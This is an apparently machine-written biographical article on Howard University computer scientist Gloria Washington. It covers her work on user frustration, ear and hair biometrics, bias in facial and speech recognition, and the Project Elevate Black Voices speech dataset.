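# Gloria Washington: Howard University computer scientist working on AI bias

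## Education, government work and research before Howard

Gloria Washington is an American computer scientist and an associate professor at Howard University in Washington, D.C. She studies how computers recognize people and their emotions, and why these systems often work less well for Black users. In her Howard faculty profile, *Gloria Washington*, she names Project Elevate Black Voices as her most notable work. For that project, Howard and Google recorded about 600 hours of African American English, the family of dialects that many Black Americans speak.

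Like Howard, the school where Washington earned her first degree is a historically Black college or university (HBCU), a US institution founded before 1964 mainly to educate Black Americans. Her research is in affective computing, which detects, models or responds to human emotion, and biometrics, which recognizes people from physical or behavioral traits such as the face, ear or voice. In slides for a National Academies meeting, she summarized biometrics as the question of who somebody is, and affective computing as the question of what she could build to change how people feel. She came to the two fields separately, to affective computing through a doctorate on emotion and then to biometrics through a fellowship on identity.

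Two other scholars with ties to Howard share her surname. Alicia Nicki Washington is also a computer scientist, now at Duke University, where her page, *Alicia Nicki Washington*, lists her as Professor of the Practice of African & African American Studies. She is easier to confuse with Gloria Washington because the two have published together. They wrote a 2018 paper with four others on early computer science education in Washington, D.C., according to Gloria Washington's website, *Affectively learning, teaching, and innovating through computing!* Talitha Washington is a mathematician who came to Howard in 2011 with mathematics degrees from Spelman College and the University of Connecticut, according to The Dig, Howard's news site.

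### Lincoln University and the water-chemistry software

Washington grew up in Kansas City, Missouri, and went to Lincoln University, a small HBCU in Jefferson City, mainly because she could afford it. (She says people often assume she means the Lincoln University in Pennsylvania.) She graduated in 2000. Lincoln University's *From Lincoln to National Recognition*, an alumni profile that draws on an interview with her, describes a scholarship, small classes and steady research jobs during term that helped pay her living costs. She remembers that everybody on campus needed an assistant who could handle computers.

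Washington first majored in business and marketing but soon switched because the classes gave her no chance to create anything, she said in an interview for *Gloria Washington* on IEEE Transmitter, a site of the engineers' professional body IEEE. She wanted to create games with Black female protagonists. She wrote her first text-only games in Basic, Pascal and C++, but mostly specialized schools offered degrees in game development, so she turned to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Accounts differ on the name of the degree she earned. In her own short career summary, published in *Great Innovative Idea* (Wright, 2016), Washington gave it as computer science. Several biographies give it as Computer Information Systems, including *Gloria Washington*, a speaker's page for the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing.

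For nearly all of her time at Lincoln, she was also an intern in the Kansas City office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). She worked on projects that analyzed bodies of water around the city, and developed software for them that could determine the levels of soluble chemicals from data on the water's chemistry. The agency gave her a bronze award for the work.

Washington recalled about 25 years later that the software was the first of its kind. She may be right, but Lincoln University gives neither the program's name nor the year of the award. The award is better evidence that the software mattered to its users than that it was the first. She says she did not appreciate at the time what agency-wide recognition meant.

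Linda Thompson, a member of the Lincoln faculty, gave Washington the idea of pursuing a doctorate. When scholarships for PhD programs in computer science came up in her junior year, Washington did not think of herself as a candidate, which she attributes to imposter syndrome. She recalls Thompson telling her, "You really should apply because you have the grades, you have the knowledge." Washington believes she would never have considered it without that push. She gave a similar account, without naming her mentor, in RITA's *Researcher Spotlight*, an interview for the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy at Howard, and added that the mentor had shown her how a PhD could be done when it looked impossible.

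She won a fellowship from the National Physical Science Consortium, which funds graduate study in the physical sciences and related fields. The fellowship brought her to Washington, D.C., where she earned a master's degree and then a PhD in computer science at George Washington University.

### The dissertation on user frustration

Washington's doctoral research examined how frustration with computers affects people's work. *Understanding the Impact of User Frustration Intensities on Task Performance* defines user frustration as the emotion that arises when someone perceives the computer to be interfering with the completion of a task. She started from the Media Equation, a thesis in communication research that people treat computers much as they treat other people, and so get angry when computers don't follow their instructions. Confusing help menus and a sense of lost control were already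 known causes of frustration, but she argued that little was known about how much frustration each one produces. Without that information, researchers cannot study whether mild frustration affects a user's work differently from intense frustration.

Washington began by deliberately frustrating people with two known methods, interfering with the task and making the system respond late. Both break basic rules of interface design, that a user should get immediate feedback and feel in control. There was good reason to expect the delays to work, because earlier experimenters had found that users who faced unwanted delays in a task were significantly more frustrated than a control group who did the same task without them.

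To measure the reaction, she recorded heart rate, posture, skin temperature and respiration while people worked. Based on earlier research, she treated raised heart rate and skin temperature as signs of frustration, along with what she calls "decreasing posture", presumably a slump.

*Quantifying Negative Affect* (Washington, 2015), a later paper with a similar design, cites BioPac's BioHarness, a chest strap that logs all four of those signals, so she probably used it in the earlier study. The paper also cites TinyMCE, a text editor for web pages, so the earlier study's task may well have involved writing or formatting text.

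Researchers can measure body signals without interrupting people's work to have them rate their own mood, as a questionnaire does. But the signals are ambiguous. A faster heartbeat could come from annoyance, concentration or climbing stairs, so Washington used the OCC theory to connect the signals to emotions.

The letters stand for Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, who set out the theory in their 1988 book *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*. They hold that emotions depend on how a person appraises a situation, so the same event can please one person and upset another. In their theory, people appraise the consequences of events against their goals, the actions of agents against their standards, and objects against their tastes. Anger combines distress (displeasure at an undesirable event) with reproach (disapproval of someone else's blameworthy action) when both concern the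 same episode.

Suppose that a program freezes just as a user is about to send off a form. She wanted the form sent, so the event is undesirable and she feels distress. If she also blames the machine, as the Media Equation would lead one to expect, then in OCC terms she is angry at it. (The example is only an illustration. Washington does not specify in her abstracts which OCC category she used for frustration.)

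The theory also has room for amounts, which is presumably why it suited her. Each emotion has a potential, which grows with such things as how undesirable the event is and how unexpected. It also has a threshold, below which the person feels nothing. For distress, the rule is roughly

$$\text{intensity} = \begin{cases}\text{potential} - \text{threshold} & \text{if potential} > \text{threshold}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

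So a half-second delay might leave a patient user at zero, while a fifth delay in a row carries her over the threshold. Ortony, Clore and Collins named the variables that raise or lower the potential but did not say how to measure or weight them, so anyone who wants to calculate a number has to decide both.

Washington's adaptation used physiological data to fill it in. Others had already turned the theory into software, and her 2015 references include Clark Elliott's Affective Reasoner of 1993 and a 2005 adaptation by Katsionis and Virvou for educational programs. Her new contribution seems to have been computing intensity from the body's signals. The whole method depends on the formula for this, which she doesn't give in the abstract of either the dissertation or the 2015 paper. If the conversion from heart rate to intensity is inaccurate, any relation between intensity and performance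 is inaccurate too.

The last step was to compare the computed intensities with measures of how well people did the task. In the abstract of the dissertation Washington poses this question and reports no answer. *Publications*, her lab's list of papers, dates the dissertation to 2011 and has two papers on the subject from 2012, one of which suggests by its title where she was heading: *Does User Frustration Really Decrease Task Performance?*

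For the 2015 paper, Washington added random delays to an application, measured users' negative feelings through body signals and the adapted OCC model of emotion, and asked users how they felt about the application. She found that productivity did not always fall when users had negative feelings, and suggested that some kinds of negative feeling might even help a user do better under the right conditions.

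The first finding, that frustration does not always harm performance, is modest and easy to believe, since a few clear cases are enough to show it. The second is more interesting but needs more support than she offers in the abstract, which omits the number of participants, the size of the effect and a description of the right conditions. More ordinary explanations also need to be ruled out. Users may hurry to make up time lost to a delay, and people tend to get faster at a task with practice, so performance could rise after an irritating event even if the irritation did no good. A comparison with people who did the same task undisturbed would help to separate these explanations.

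Even the modest finding is useful for software design, though. A team that judges a program only by how quickly people finish their tasks could miss that the program makes them miserable.

### Government contractors and the Clemson fellowship

In the 2016 summary that Wright published, Washington says that she had worked for government contracting companies "like Booz Allen Hamilton and MITRE". Booz Allen Hamilton is a consulting firm with large federal contracts, and MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for federal agencies. She puts her total time in consulting and software development at more than thirteen years, but gives no dates or duties for either company.

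The thirteen years of work cannot all have come after her studies. Only sixteen years passed between her graduation from Lincoln and the 2016 summary, and in that time she also earned a master's degree and a doctorate and held a two-year fellowship. Either much of the work overlapped with her degrees, or the thirteen years include the EPA internship, or both.

Other biographies give a different figure and description. Ateneo's *Dr Gloria Washington on empathetic fitness trackers*, a notice of a talk she gave, credits her with more than fifteen years "in Government service", and blackcomputeHER's *Gloria Washington* uses the same phrase. Strictly, the phrase does not fit the two employers she names, since people who work for contractors are not government employees, but it could loosely cover the contractors, the EPA and the fellowship together. Her own wording from 2016 is safer to rely on.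 According to a summary of her interview on the Modern Figures Podcast, her later move from industry to academia let her concentrate on mentoring the next generation of Black women in computing.

After her PhD, Washington held a two-year Intelligence Community Postdoctoral Fellowship at Clemson University in South Carolina. The program pays researchers to work on unclassified questions of interest to US intelligence agencies. According to Ateneo, she worked there on identifying people from pictures of their ears alone.

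Ears can be used to identify people because the ridges and hollows of the outer ear differ from person to person, and the ear, unlike the face, keeps its shape when somebody smiles or frowns. A typical system first finds the ear in a photograph and separates it from the hair and background. It then reduces the ear's shape and texture to a set of numbers and looks for the closest match among the ears on file. Long hair, an earring or an awkward camera angle can spoil the match.

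*A Fusion Approach To Multimedia Biometric Verification*, a Zintellect research posting with no stated link to Washington's project, shows the intelligence agencies' interest in such traits. It lists ear features with the face, fingerprints, iris, voice, handwriting, gait and scent. It proposes combining several traits because each has limitations, and an analyst cannot reliably sort a large volume of data by one alone. On that view, the ear is useful as an extra clue, for instance when a camera has caught only the side of somebody's head.

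It is hard to judge how far Washington got with her ear recognition project at Clemson, since the evidence for it so far is one sentence in a biography. The earliest paper on ear recognition listed in *Gloria J. Washington*, her page on the online computer science bibliography dblp, dates from 2022, well into her time at Howard. The page lacks both of the 2012 papers on frustration, so she may have published an earlier paper on ear recognition that is also missing.

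Washington continued to study emotion during this time and co-wrote the 2015 Clemson paper on frustration. By May 2016 she was an assistant professor at Howard. That month she presented a poster at a computing research symposium on "affective biometrics", which combined the study of emotion with biometrics.

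## The Affective Biometrics Lab: emotion, identity and computing education

By 2015, Washington was at Howard and publishing work on health technology. By 2016, she was an assistant professor there and directed the Affective Biometrics Lab, which she founded to study how computers recognize emotion and identity.

Washington has described the lab's mission in different ways. In an early version, on her Grace Hopper page, it was to improve the everyday lives of underserved people with technology that can identify them or recognize their emotions. By April 2020, in slides for the National Academies, she wanted the lab to "give voices to individuals or communities that feel marginalized", partly through entrepreneurship. In 2022 she kept that aim and matched the lab's questions to methods, such as wearable sensors to detect what a person feels and machine learning to predict how the person will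 react.

The lab's projects range from sickle cell disease to curly hair, but most start from the complaint that developers build recognition software around people unlike those Washington wants to serve.

### The argument about biased databases

Washington stated the complaint most directly in the 2016 summary that Wright published. Recognition software learns from a database of examples, and she wrote that these databases usually include only people from majority populations. Biometric systems also seem to fail, or at least lose accuracy, on people with darker skin.

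She doesn't explain how the first two facts would produce the third, but the explanation is easy to infer. Like ear recognition software, a face recognition program reduces each picture to numbers and reports a match when two sets are close enough. During training, it learns which details best distinguish the people in the database. If nearly all of them are white, it learns details that distinguish white faces. Two Black strangers can then get almost the same numbers, and the program mistakes one for the other.

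Larger studies later confirmed the gap in accuracy. National Geographic's *The battle for the soul of artificial intelligence* (2021), a podcast episode with Washington as a guest, covers two of them. In 2019, MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini told Congress about tests of software that guesses a person's gender from their face. Products from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had error rates of at most 1 percent for lighter-skinned men but, in the worst case, more than 30 percent for darker-skinned women. The same year, Patrick Grother's team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated face recognition software from 99 developers and found that it misidentified African Americans and Asians 10 to 100 times more often than white people.

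Neither result proves that skewed databases are the cause. A better test would be to train the same program twice, once on a skewed database and once on a balanced one of the same size, and see whether the gap closes.

Washington wrote in 2016 that Howard was developing a culturally diverse database under her direction and would make it public that autumn. It does not seem to have come out, and no title in *Publications*, which runs to 2021, describes such a database. *AB Lab Projects*, an undated page from the Affective Biometrics Lab, describes the lab as still creating an "inclusive dataset" of ear images, which may or may not have grown out of the 2016 plan.

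### The 2021 podcast on facial recognition

The National Geographic episode begins with Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb. Police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 because software had wrongly matched him to a blurry surveillance photo. They held him overnight and eventually dropped the charges.

Washington's explanation was mostly about picture quality. Investigators compare a fuzzy still from a video with a sharp mug shot, and the software sometimes matches two different people. She did not blame the police, who in her view are too busy to look closely at its recommendations. But Detroit's police had been warned that the match was only a lead, and still nobody checked it properly.

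The host then asked whether such software is more biased toward Black Americans. "A computer, from the perspective of a computer scientist, cannot be biased," Washington answered. She attributed the failures to image processing, saying that the features of a darker face are harder to make out in bad light and that hair can cover some of them. She wanted researchers to develop techniques that pick out the features more common in darker-skinned people.

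Presumably she meant that a computer has no prejudices, because later in the interview she talks about "the bias that's going on". But even a program without prejudices is biased in the ordinary technical sense if its errors fall more heavily on one group, and Grother's results easily meet that standard. He also told the podcast that false matches varied by race even with "essentially pristine" passport-style photos. So fuzzy stills and poor lighting may help explain what happened to Williams, but they can't fully explain the racial gap. Washington's older argument about databases fits Grother's finding better.

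She still made that argument on the podcast, where she called the skew an academic problem, since much of the data comes from college students, who are not very diverse in age or ethnicity. In National Geographic's *In Conversation*, a bonus episode from February 2021, she said she had seen this firsthand as a postdoctoral researcher. Database makers usually count men and women and Black and white people but don't record ethnicity within those groups, so she spent her days looking through the pictures.

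One dataset, from Hong Kong, had at least a million images. Washington says she looked at a million over three years, although her biographies list the fellowship as two years long. She describes the work as tedious, but the total is quite possible, since it would take about one picture every twenty seconds over three years of full-time work.

Her long-term remedy was to change who builds the software. She said that Black people made up less than 3 percent of skilled workers at companies like Google and Facebook, and argued that more varied teams would notice failures that the current ones miss. That is plausible, but a varied team with a skewed database would still have to collect better data.

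### SpareMe and the measurement of stress

In her health projects, Washington returned to her dissertation's method of inferring emotion from body signals. She now also wanted the computer to respond to the emotion.

*Spare Me* (Washington, Ward and Kameka, 2015) describes a phone tool for adolescents with sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder in which red blood cells bend into a sickle shape and clog blood vessels, causing attacks of severe pain. According to the abstract, more than 100,000 people in the United States have the disease, and 60 percent of patients aged ten to nineteen have at least one painful event a year.

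The tool composed empathetic instant messages about coping and staying healthy, based on the user's heart rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats varies), pain level, diet and fluid intake. Dehydration can help bring on an attack, for example, so a patient who has drunk little and reports rising pain could get a sympathetic note with a reminder to drink.

In 2015 the three researchers had this communication strategy, but the tool would predict crises only "once complete". They report no trial in the abstract, so it is unclear whether the messages changed what teenagers did or reduced their attacks. The predictions would also need to be quite accurate to be useful, because frequent false alarms would frighten users or teach them to ignore the tool.

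Washington worked on this with clinicians at Howard University Hospital, and later turned to younger children. In the talk that Ateneo announced, she said that chronically ill children usually start learning to manage their disease at around ten or twelve, when some already have unhealthy habits. Fitness trackers didn't help because companies had designed them for adults. She proposed an empathetic tracker with games, which would also let children teach their friends and caregivers about the disease through show and tell.

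The other early health project concerned trauma. In the summer of 2016 the lab was running pilot studies of "soothing technologies" for inner-city youths with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and of software that recognizes people from their heartbeats. That year Remington Holt, Sarah Jones and Washington also published *Measuring Stress, Anxiety, and Depression in PTSD Sufferers Using Micro-Movements from Video*, a paper of five pages that appears in *Affectively learning, teaching, and innovating through computing!*

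Unlike the chest strap Washington had cited in her frustration research, a camera doesn't require the patient to wear anything. Software of this kind typically tracks points on the face from one frame to the next and looks for small movements that go along with distress. It is hard to show that these movements indicate distress, because a twitch can also come from tiredness. Researchers have to compare the software's results with a clinician's assessment or an established questionnaire, ideally in people whose data was not used to develop it.

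Washington doesn't give the outcome of the pilots in her later slides, and no later title on the lab's list mentions the video method. Researchers at the University of South Florida have also used video to try to detect PTSD in children from head position, gaze and facial movement. They recorded 18 sessions, with more than 100 minutes of video per child, then kept the movement data and discarded the identifiable video. They also took into account whether the child was talking to a parent or a clinician, since the same expression may mean different things in the two conversations.

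### Microaggressions

A microaggression is a remark or action, often unintended, that slights someone as a member of a marginalized group. Washington told National Geographic that she often said the wrong thing herself and wondered why no technology helped her improve.

Software needs examples to recognize such remarks. Washington, Mance and colleagues (2021) presented a dataset of them in *ABL-MICRO*. The lab describes the method in *Classifying Microaggressions Using Machine Learning Algorithms*. The researchers listened to popular American television shows, annotated the offensive lines, and gathered more text from websites that contained microaggressions. They collected over three thousand text and sound examples of racist, sexist and homophobic remarks, mostly aimed at people of color and women.

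Breitfeller and colleagues (2019) had already made two text datasets of microaggressions in *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild*, one of incidents that the targets remembered and one of gender-based remarks from social media. Washington's group contributed audio data, which matters because tone of voice can turn a compliment into an insult.

They chose television because it is easy to get and its dialogue often resembles natural conversation. But the dialogue is scripted, and a writer usually needs the audience to notice a slight. People often miss slights in real life, so software trained on sitcoms may do worse in an office.

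Notes from the AffCon workshop (2021) record a question about type 2 errors, meaning the microaggressions that a detector would miss. The answer was that the dataset was mostly for implicit bias training and should be used only in that context. Another question was about context, with "what country are you from?" as the example. This is small talk at an international conference but can insult someone who was born down the street.

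The lab then trained a classifier, a program that sorts remarks into categories. The researchers combined racial microaggressions from sitcoms and gender microaggressions from a website into one dataset with two classes. They used a support vector machine, which treats the examples as points in a mathematical space and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. They tested it by cross-validation, in which the program repeatedly trains on most of the data and sorts the rest.

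It reached 72.8 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 65.9 percent. The F1 score combines precision $P$ (the share of remarks put in a class that belong there) with recall $R$ (the share of that class that the program finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

There is reason to discount these modest scores further, because the lab's page doesn't give the size of each class. If 70 percent of the remarks were racial, a program that answered "racial" every time would get 70 percent accuracy.

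The sources of the data are a bigger problem. If the two classes were racial and gender remarks, as the description suggests, then one class was all television dialogue and the other all website text. The program could have separated them by style without learning anything about race or gender. Its training data also seems to have included no harmless remarks, so it could predict which kind of microaggression a sentence was but not whether it was one at all, which is what a person trying not to give offense needs to know.

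Language models have since outperformed support vector machines at this kind of task, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The questions about context and data would also apply to a newer model.

### Ears, hair and tweets for government agencies

In her March 2022 slides, Washington presented three projects with ties to national security. The first, like her Clemson fellowship, was about ears. It was for ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for defense and intelligence agencies.

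The lab introduced a scheme for classifying ears and tested how robust recognition algorithms are. Sorting ears into types can speed up a search because the software has to compare a new ear only with others of its type. But if the software gets the type wrong, it will not find the right person.

Saurav Aryal, one of Washington's doctoral students, worked on the step before that, finding the ear in the picture. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Aryal, 2020) lists his dissertation topic as ear recognition with Mask R-CNN, a neural network that locates an object in an image and marks which pixels belong to it. He wanted the recognition to work from multiple views, so that the camera angle would matter less.

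Washington gives no accuracy figures in the slides. The University of Georgia's *Ear recognition may be more convenient if you're masking* reports accuracy of up to 99 percent for a system developed by a team there. But that system authenticates people, for example to unlock a device, by comparing an ear with one person's records. Finding an unknown person in a large file is much harder. If a system wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand, a search through a thousand strangers will produce at least one false match about 63 percent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

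The hair project began with a student's idea. People of Color in Tech's *Expressing Creativity Through Code* (2018) describes how Kymberlee Hill, a computer science student at Howard, talked with a friend in 2016 about how much they spent on hair products. They wondered whether a photograph of someone's hair could show which products would suit it. Hill took the question to her research professor, wrote a grant proposal, interviewed women with natural hair, analyzed pictures of it, and built a prototype.

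She turned it into a company, Curl IQ, and planned to launch the app at the end of 2018. In April 2020 Washington listed Hill as its chief executive and noted that it had begun as undergraduate research. Curl IQ had money from one startup accelerator and was a finalist for Sephora's accelerator, but Hill was still adjusting the prototype to learn better from pictures of textured hair.

By 2022 Washington also had a grant from the Department of Homeland Security for software that recognizes hair type. The software uses the Andre Walker system, which dates from a 1997 book by Walker, according to Allure Philippines' *The Curl Pattern Chart Is Long Overdue for an Upgrade*. Type 1 is straight, type 2 wavy, type 3 curly and type 4 coily or kinky, with letters for how tight the pattern is. Walker meant the system to help customers choose products. The department's purpose is less obvious, but hair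 type could help to describe an unknown person or narrow down who they might be.

The lab had a working prototype and was trying to improve its accuracy under different conditions. Some of the difficulty must come from the categories. Hair varies continuously and one head can have several patterns, so two people may well disagree about the right label.

The third project, for the National Security Agency (NSA), combined sentiment analysis of tweets, which aims to classify them as positive or negative, with code-switching, or changing dialect or language to suit the listener. Simple sentiment software relies on positive and negative words, so it makes mistakes when "bad" is praise or a tweet changes language halfway. Washington's group used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process words in order and can use information from earlier ones. The slides have no results for this project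 either.

On its projects page, the Affective Biometrics Lab says the study examined how people use code-switching "to hide sentiment" in social media. Its funders were the National Science Foundation (NSF), the NSA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the defense contractor Northrop Grumman.

This fits awkwardly with the aim of giving marginalized people a voice. Someone who code-switches to hide a feeling presumably doesn't want an intelligence agency to find it. The ear research raises a similar question, since software that recognizes Black people more accurately would spare some of them a false arrest but would also make them easier to track. Washington's argument about biased databases concerns accuracy and doesn't settle who should have the technology once it is accurate.

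### Computing education

The rest of Washington's research at Howard was on how to teach computing and to whom. Her regular co-authors were Marlon Mejias and Legand Burge, who had worked at Howard since 1999, long before she arrived, according to his CV (Burge, 2026). Papers with one or both of them make up more than a third of the lab's publication list up to 2021. Their subjects include culturally relevant teaching, threats to students' sense of belonging, and Tech Exchange, a program with Google that prepares Black and Latino undergraduates for technical careers.

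In 2016 Washington was about to hold a summer camp called #WatchMeCode to teach more than 100 young men of color to code. She hoped to take it to Baltimore, Atlanta and Houston. By 2020 she had paired it with #WatchMeInnovate and described the teaching as entirely hands-on. It was meant to give the boys confidence, communication skills and the belief that they could develop and own the next big thing in technology.

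Her research question for the camp was whether innovation and entrepreneurship could raise Black boys' self-efficacy (their belief that they can succeed at something) and their high school graduation rates. Researchers can measure self-efficacy with a questionnaire before and after the camp. Measuring the effect on graduation rates is much harder because they would have to follow the boys for years. They would also have to compare them with similar boys who did not attend, since boys who sign up for a coding camp may be more likely to graduate anyway. Washington, Mejias and Burge published papers on the approach in 2019 and 2020, both about attracting boys to computer science, which is a more realistic goal for a summer camp.

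Another project, Bison Hacks the Yard, used Howard's campus to teach data structures, which are ways of organizing information in a program. An app located the student and asked which data structure the place most resembled. At the Alpha Kappa Alpha sorority's tree, the answer was presumably a tree, in which each item branches into others. The student also learned there about Katherine Johnson, the Black mathematician who calculated flight paths for NASA.

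Washington also brought undergraduates into the lab early, before they understood all the details. She told National Geographic in 2021 that she worked with about 15. When they asked her why nobody made technology for them, she asked what they would build or what company they would start. She argued that there should be as many AI techniques as there are barbershops, and that students should not be afraid to make their own. Curl IQ is the clearest example of a student doing so.

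Washington won the undergraduate research mentoring award of the National Center for Women and Information Technology (NCWIT). Howard University announced it as a 2021 award, while her faculty profile there dates it to 2022. The university credited her with mentoring many students through a Homeland Security grant for research in biometrics and cybersecurity. She also helped to lead I-RISE Scholars, a program in which undergraduates worked directly with her graduate students. Washington said that her students were creating their own opportunities "rather than asking for a seat at the table".

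She was still an assistant professor in her slides of March 2022. By autumn 2023 she was an associate professor.

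## Project Elevate Black Voices: a speech dataset owned by Howard

On September 20, 2023, Howard and Google announced Project Elevate Black Voices, which Washington had conceived with Google researcher Courtney Heldreth. Washington had long criticized image databases because software works worst for the people its training data leaves out. The project addressed the same problem in speech, this time with Google paying to collect the missing data.

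### Errors on African American English

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, which turns speech into text, is trained on recordings paired with transcripts. Few of those recordings contain African American English (AAE), so the software has few examples of AAE pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary to learn from. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a study of how users experience ASR bias, identifies this imbalance as the main reason the software has higher error rates for Black speakers.

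The usual measure is the word error rate. Researchers compare the software's transcript with a careful human one and count the words that the software substituted ($S$), deleted ($D$) and inserted ($I$). They then divide by $N$, the number of words in the human transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Suppose someone says "He a pastor and he be working late on Sundays" and the software writes "He is a pastor and he'd be working late Sundays". It has inserted "is", replaced "he" with "he'd" and dropped "on", making three errors in ten words, a rate of 30 percent. The three errors count equally, but only the second really changes the meaning. In AAE, "he be working" means that he does so regularly, and "he'd be working" loses that.

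The best-known measurement of the gap is now mainly of historical interest. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest rates (27 and 15 percent) and Apple the highest (45 and 23 percent). If an error rate above 50 percent makes a transcript useless, the transcripts were useless for 23 percent of Black speakers' clips and 1.6 percent of white speakers' clips.

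Koenecke and her co-authors also looked for the cause of the gap and ruled out missing vocabulary, because the systems' word lists covered 98 to 99 percent of what both groups said. Grammar did not seem to explain it either. Language models, which predict each word from the ones before it, did worse on "he a pastor" than on "he's a pastor", but overall they predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so the researchers concluded that the systems had trouble with the sounds of Black speakers' speech.

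The two groups' interviews came from separate collections, so differences in recording quality may explain part of the gap. They probably don't explain all of it, since clips with more features of AAE tended to have more errors. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also attributes such a gap to pronunciation. Its speakers read single words in a fixed phrase, so differences in grammar could hardly affect the results, and the average error rate was 20 percent for African American speakers and 15 percent for white speakers. But the study included only four speakers from each group, and its tests of the software date from 2022.

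A more recent study, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models that anyone can download on recordings of Americans reading the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with every model. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5 percent for Black speakers and 2.8 percent for white speakers. Its rate for Black speakers was the lowest in the study, but its relative gap was the largest. With OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, the rates were 10.2 and 9.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

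Software transcribes read sentences much more accurately than conversation, so these figures don't show that the error rate for Black speakers has fallen from 35 percent to 8.5 percent. A script also removes the grammar and vocabulary of AAE and leaves only the accent. The gap is probably wider in everyday speech than in this test.

Larger models may not close the gap on their own. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the gap between standard and minority accents had clearly narrowed on only two of eight datasets. They mostly used speech from people who had learned English as a second language and did not test AAE, so their result supports a project like Washington's only indirectly.

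### Why natural speech is scarce

Black users respond to speech recognition errors by changing how they talk. Before the project began, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* that these errors harmed African American users and made them feel "othered".

Heldreth (2023), in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, explains that Black users have learned to drop AAE when they talk to a device, so the recordings Google gets from its products rarely contain natural AAE. This leaves the software with little AAE to learn from, so users have to keep adjusting. Google's privacy policies also limit what it can collect. Washington had already studied such code-switching in tweets, where people used it to hide their feelings from other readers rather than to get a device to follow their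 commands.

Google had tried to get around the shortage with software. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a classifier that learned from a small amount of known AAE and then picked out more of it from other audio. Heldreth said this approach was not enough because of code-switching. A classifier can't find speech that people have suppressed, so somebody had to record people speaking naturally.

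### Origin and collection

Washington told The Hilltop, Howard's student newspaper, that the project was introduced almost five years earlier with Heldreth, who had first identified the problem. The article, *Howard And Google Partner To Improve Speech Recognition for Black Users*, is undated but came out after the data collection had finished, which puts the start in the early 2020s. In 2022, Washington and Ngueajio published a survey of bias in automatic speech recognition and ways to reduce it.

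Under the 2023 agreement, Google would pay for the project, do user research and provide the recording infrastructure. Howard would recruit the participants, manage the vendors, coordinate with other HBCUs and maintain the recordings. Google also needed Howard because technology companies had usually collected such data through outside vendors, who did not always know the culture well, and people had reasons not to trust them.

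The team therefore began with public events. According to Howard University, Black panelists who lived and worked in each city led discussions about Black culture, technology and the growing presence of AI. Lucretia Williams, the project lead, wanted people to feel safe enough to ask uncomfortable questions about data privacy. The team waited until the end to invite attendees to sign up for three weeks of recording. Washington said in 2023 that people had talked about the city's slang at an event in the Washington area, and that events in Atlanta, Alabama and Houston would follow. The team also worked with Black churches and other HBCUs, and traveled as far as California.

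More than 530 African Americans in 32 states took part, according to the magazine Washingtonian. They answered questions such as "What are your hobbies?" and received up to $599 each. The recordings total about 600 hours, or a little over an hour per person.

Open questions suit the purpose better than a script because people choose their own words. The researchers also put references to Black culture and ways of speaking into the questions. Even so, someone who has spent years adjusting their speech for machines may do the same when recording for a project with Google's name on it. The events were presumably meant to reduce that, but only a linguist's analysis of the recordings would show how well they worked. People who attend a discussion about AI may also differ from those who don't. "We didn't get everything," Washington told The Hilltop, and the team wants to add states with smaller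 Black populations, such as Arizona.

A Black-owned company transcribed the recordings. David Green, an expert on AAE at Howard, had said at the start that guides to the nuances of Black speech would be important. They matter because ASR software is trained and tested against human transcripts. If a transcriber changes "he a pastor" to "he's a pastor", the software learns to make the same change, and a system that correctly writes what the speaker said is marked wrong.

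Howard released the result in June 2025 as the Howard African American English Dataset 1.0. Its 600 hours are a tiny fraction of the 680,000 hours that OpenAI used to train Whisper, but they are enough to be useful for adapting a model already trained on English. One of the models that Ginjala and her co-authors tested had been adapted this way with 960 hours of other speech.

### Credit and lessons

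Google's announcement and NPR's *With new research, your smart speaker might better understand African American English* called Washington the principal investigator, the researcher formally responsible for a funded project. Howard's 2025 release called Washington and Google's Heldreth co-principal investigators. The titles are compatible if Washington was responsible for Howard's side and Heldreth for Google's.

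Neither title means she ran the collection day to day. Washingtonian credits the idea to Washington and Heldreth but says Williams had spent much of the previous two years leading the effort. Jazette Johnson, another research scientist at Howard, was on the core team in its first year. The fairest description of Washington is the project's co-founder and senior researcher, and Williams deserves much of the credit for getting 530 people to record themselves.

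In their 2025 case study, *Centering Black Voices*, Johnson, Williams, Nias, Aryal and Washington describe what they learned from collecting a large amount of speech at an HBCU. Johnson presented the study at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, in Yokohama, Japan. Howard University says the project always tends to get a lively reaction from audiences.

Howard University's *A Tool for All* describes a chapter in the book *AI for Community* in which Williams drew her own lessons. She thinks researchers have to earn trust throughout a project. The team met members of each community, paid the participants, sent them newsletters and wrote guidelines for institutions that would use the recordings. Williams was still uneasy, writing that when powerful institutions have Black people's data, it "historically has never ended well", but she thinks Black people will be excluded from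 future technology if nobody collects their data.

That is a reasonable argument for collecting the data, as long as somebody can keep those institutions in check. Howard tries to do this by owning the dataset.

### Voice privacy and Washington's NPR interview

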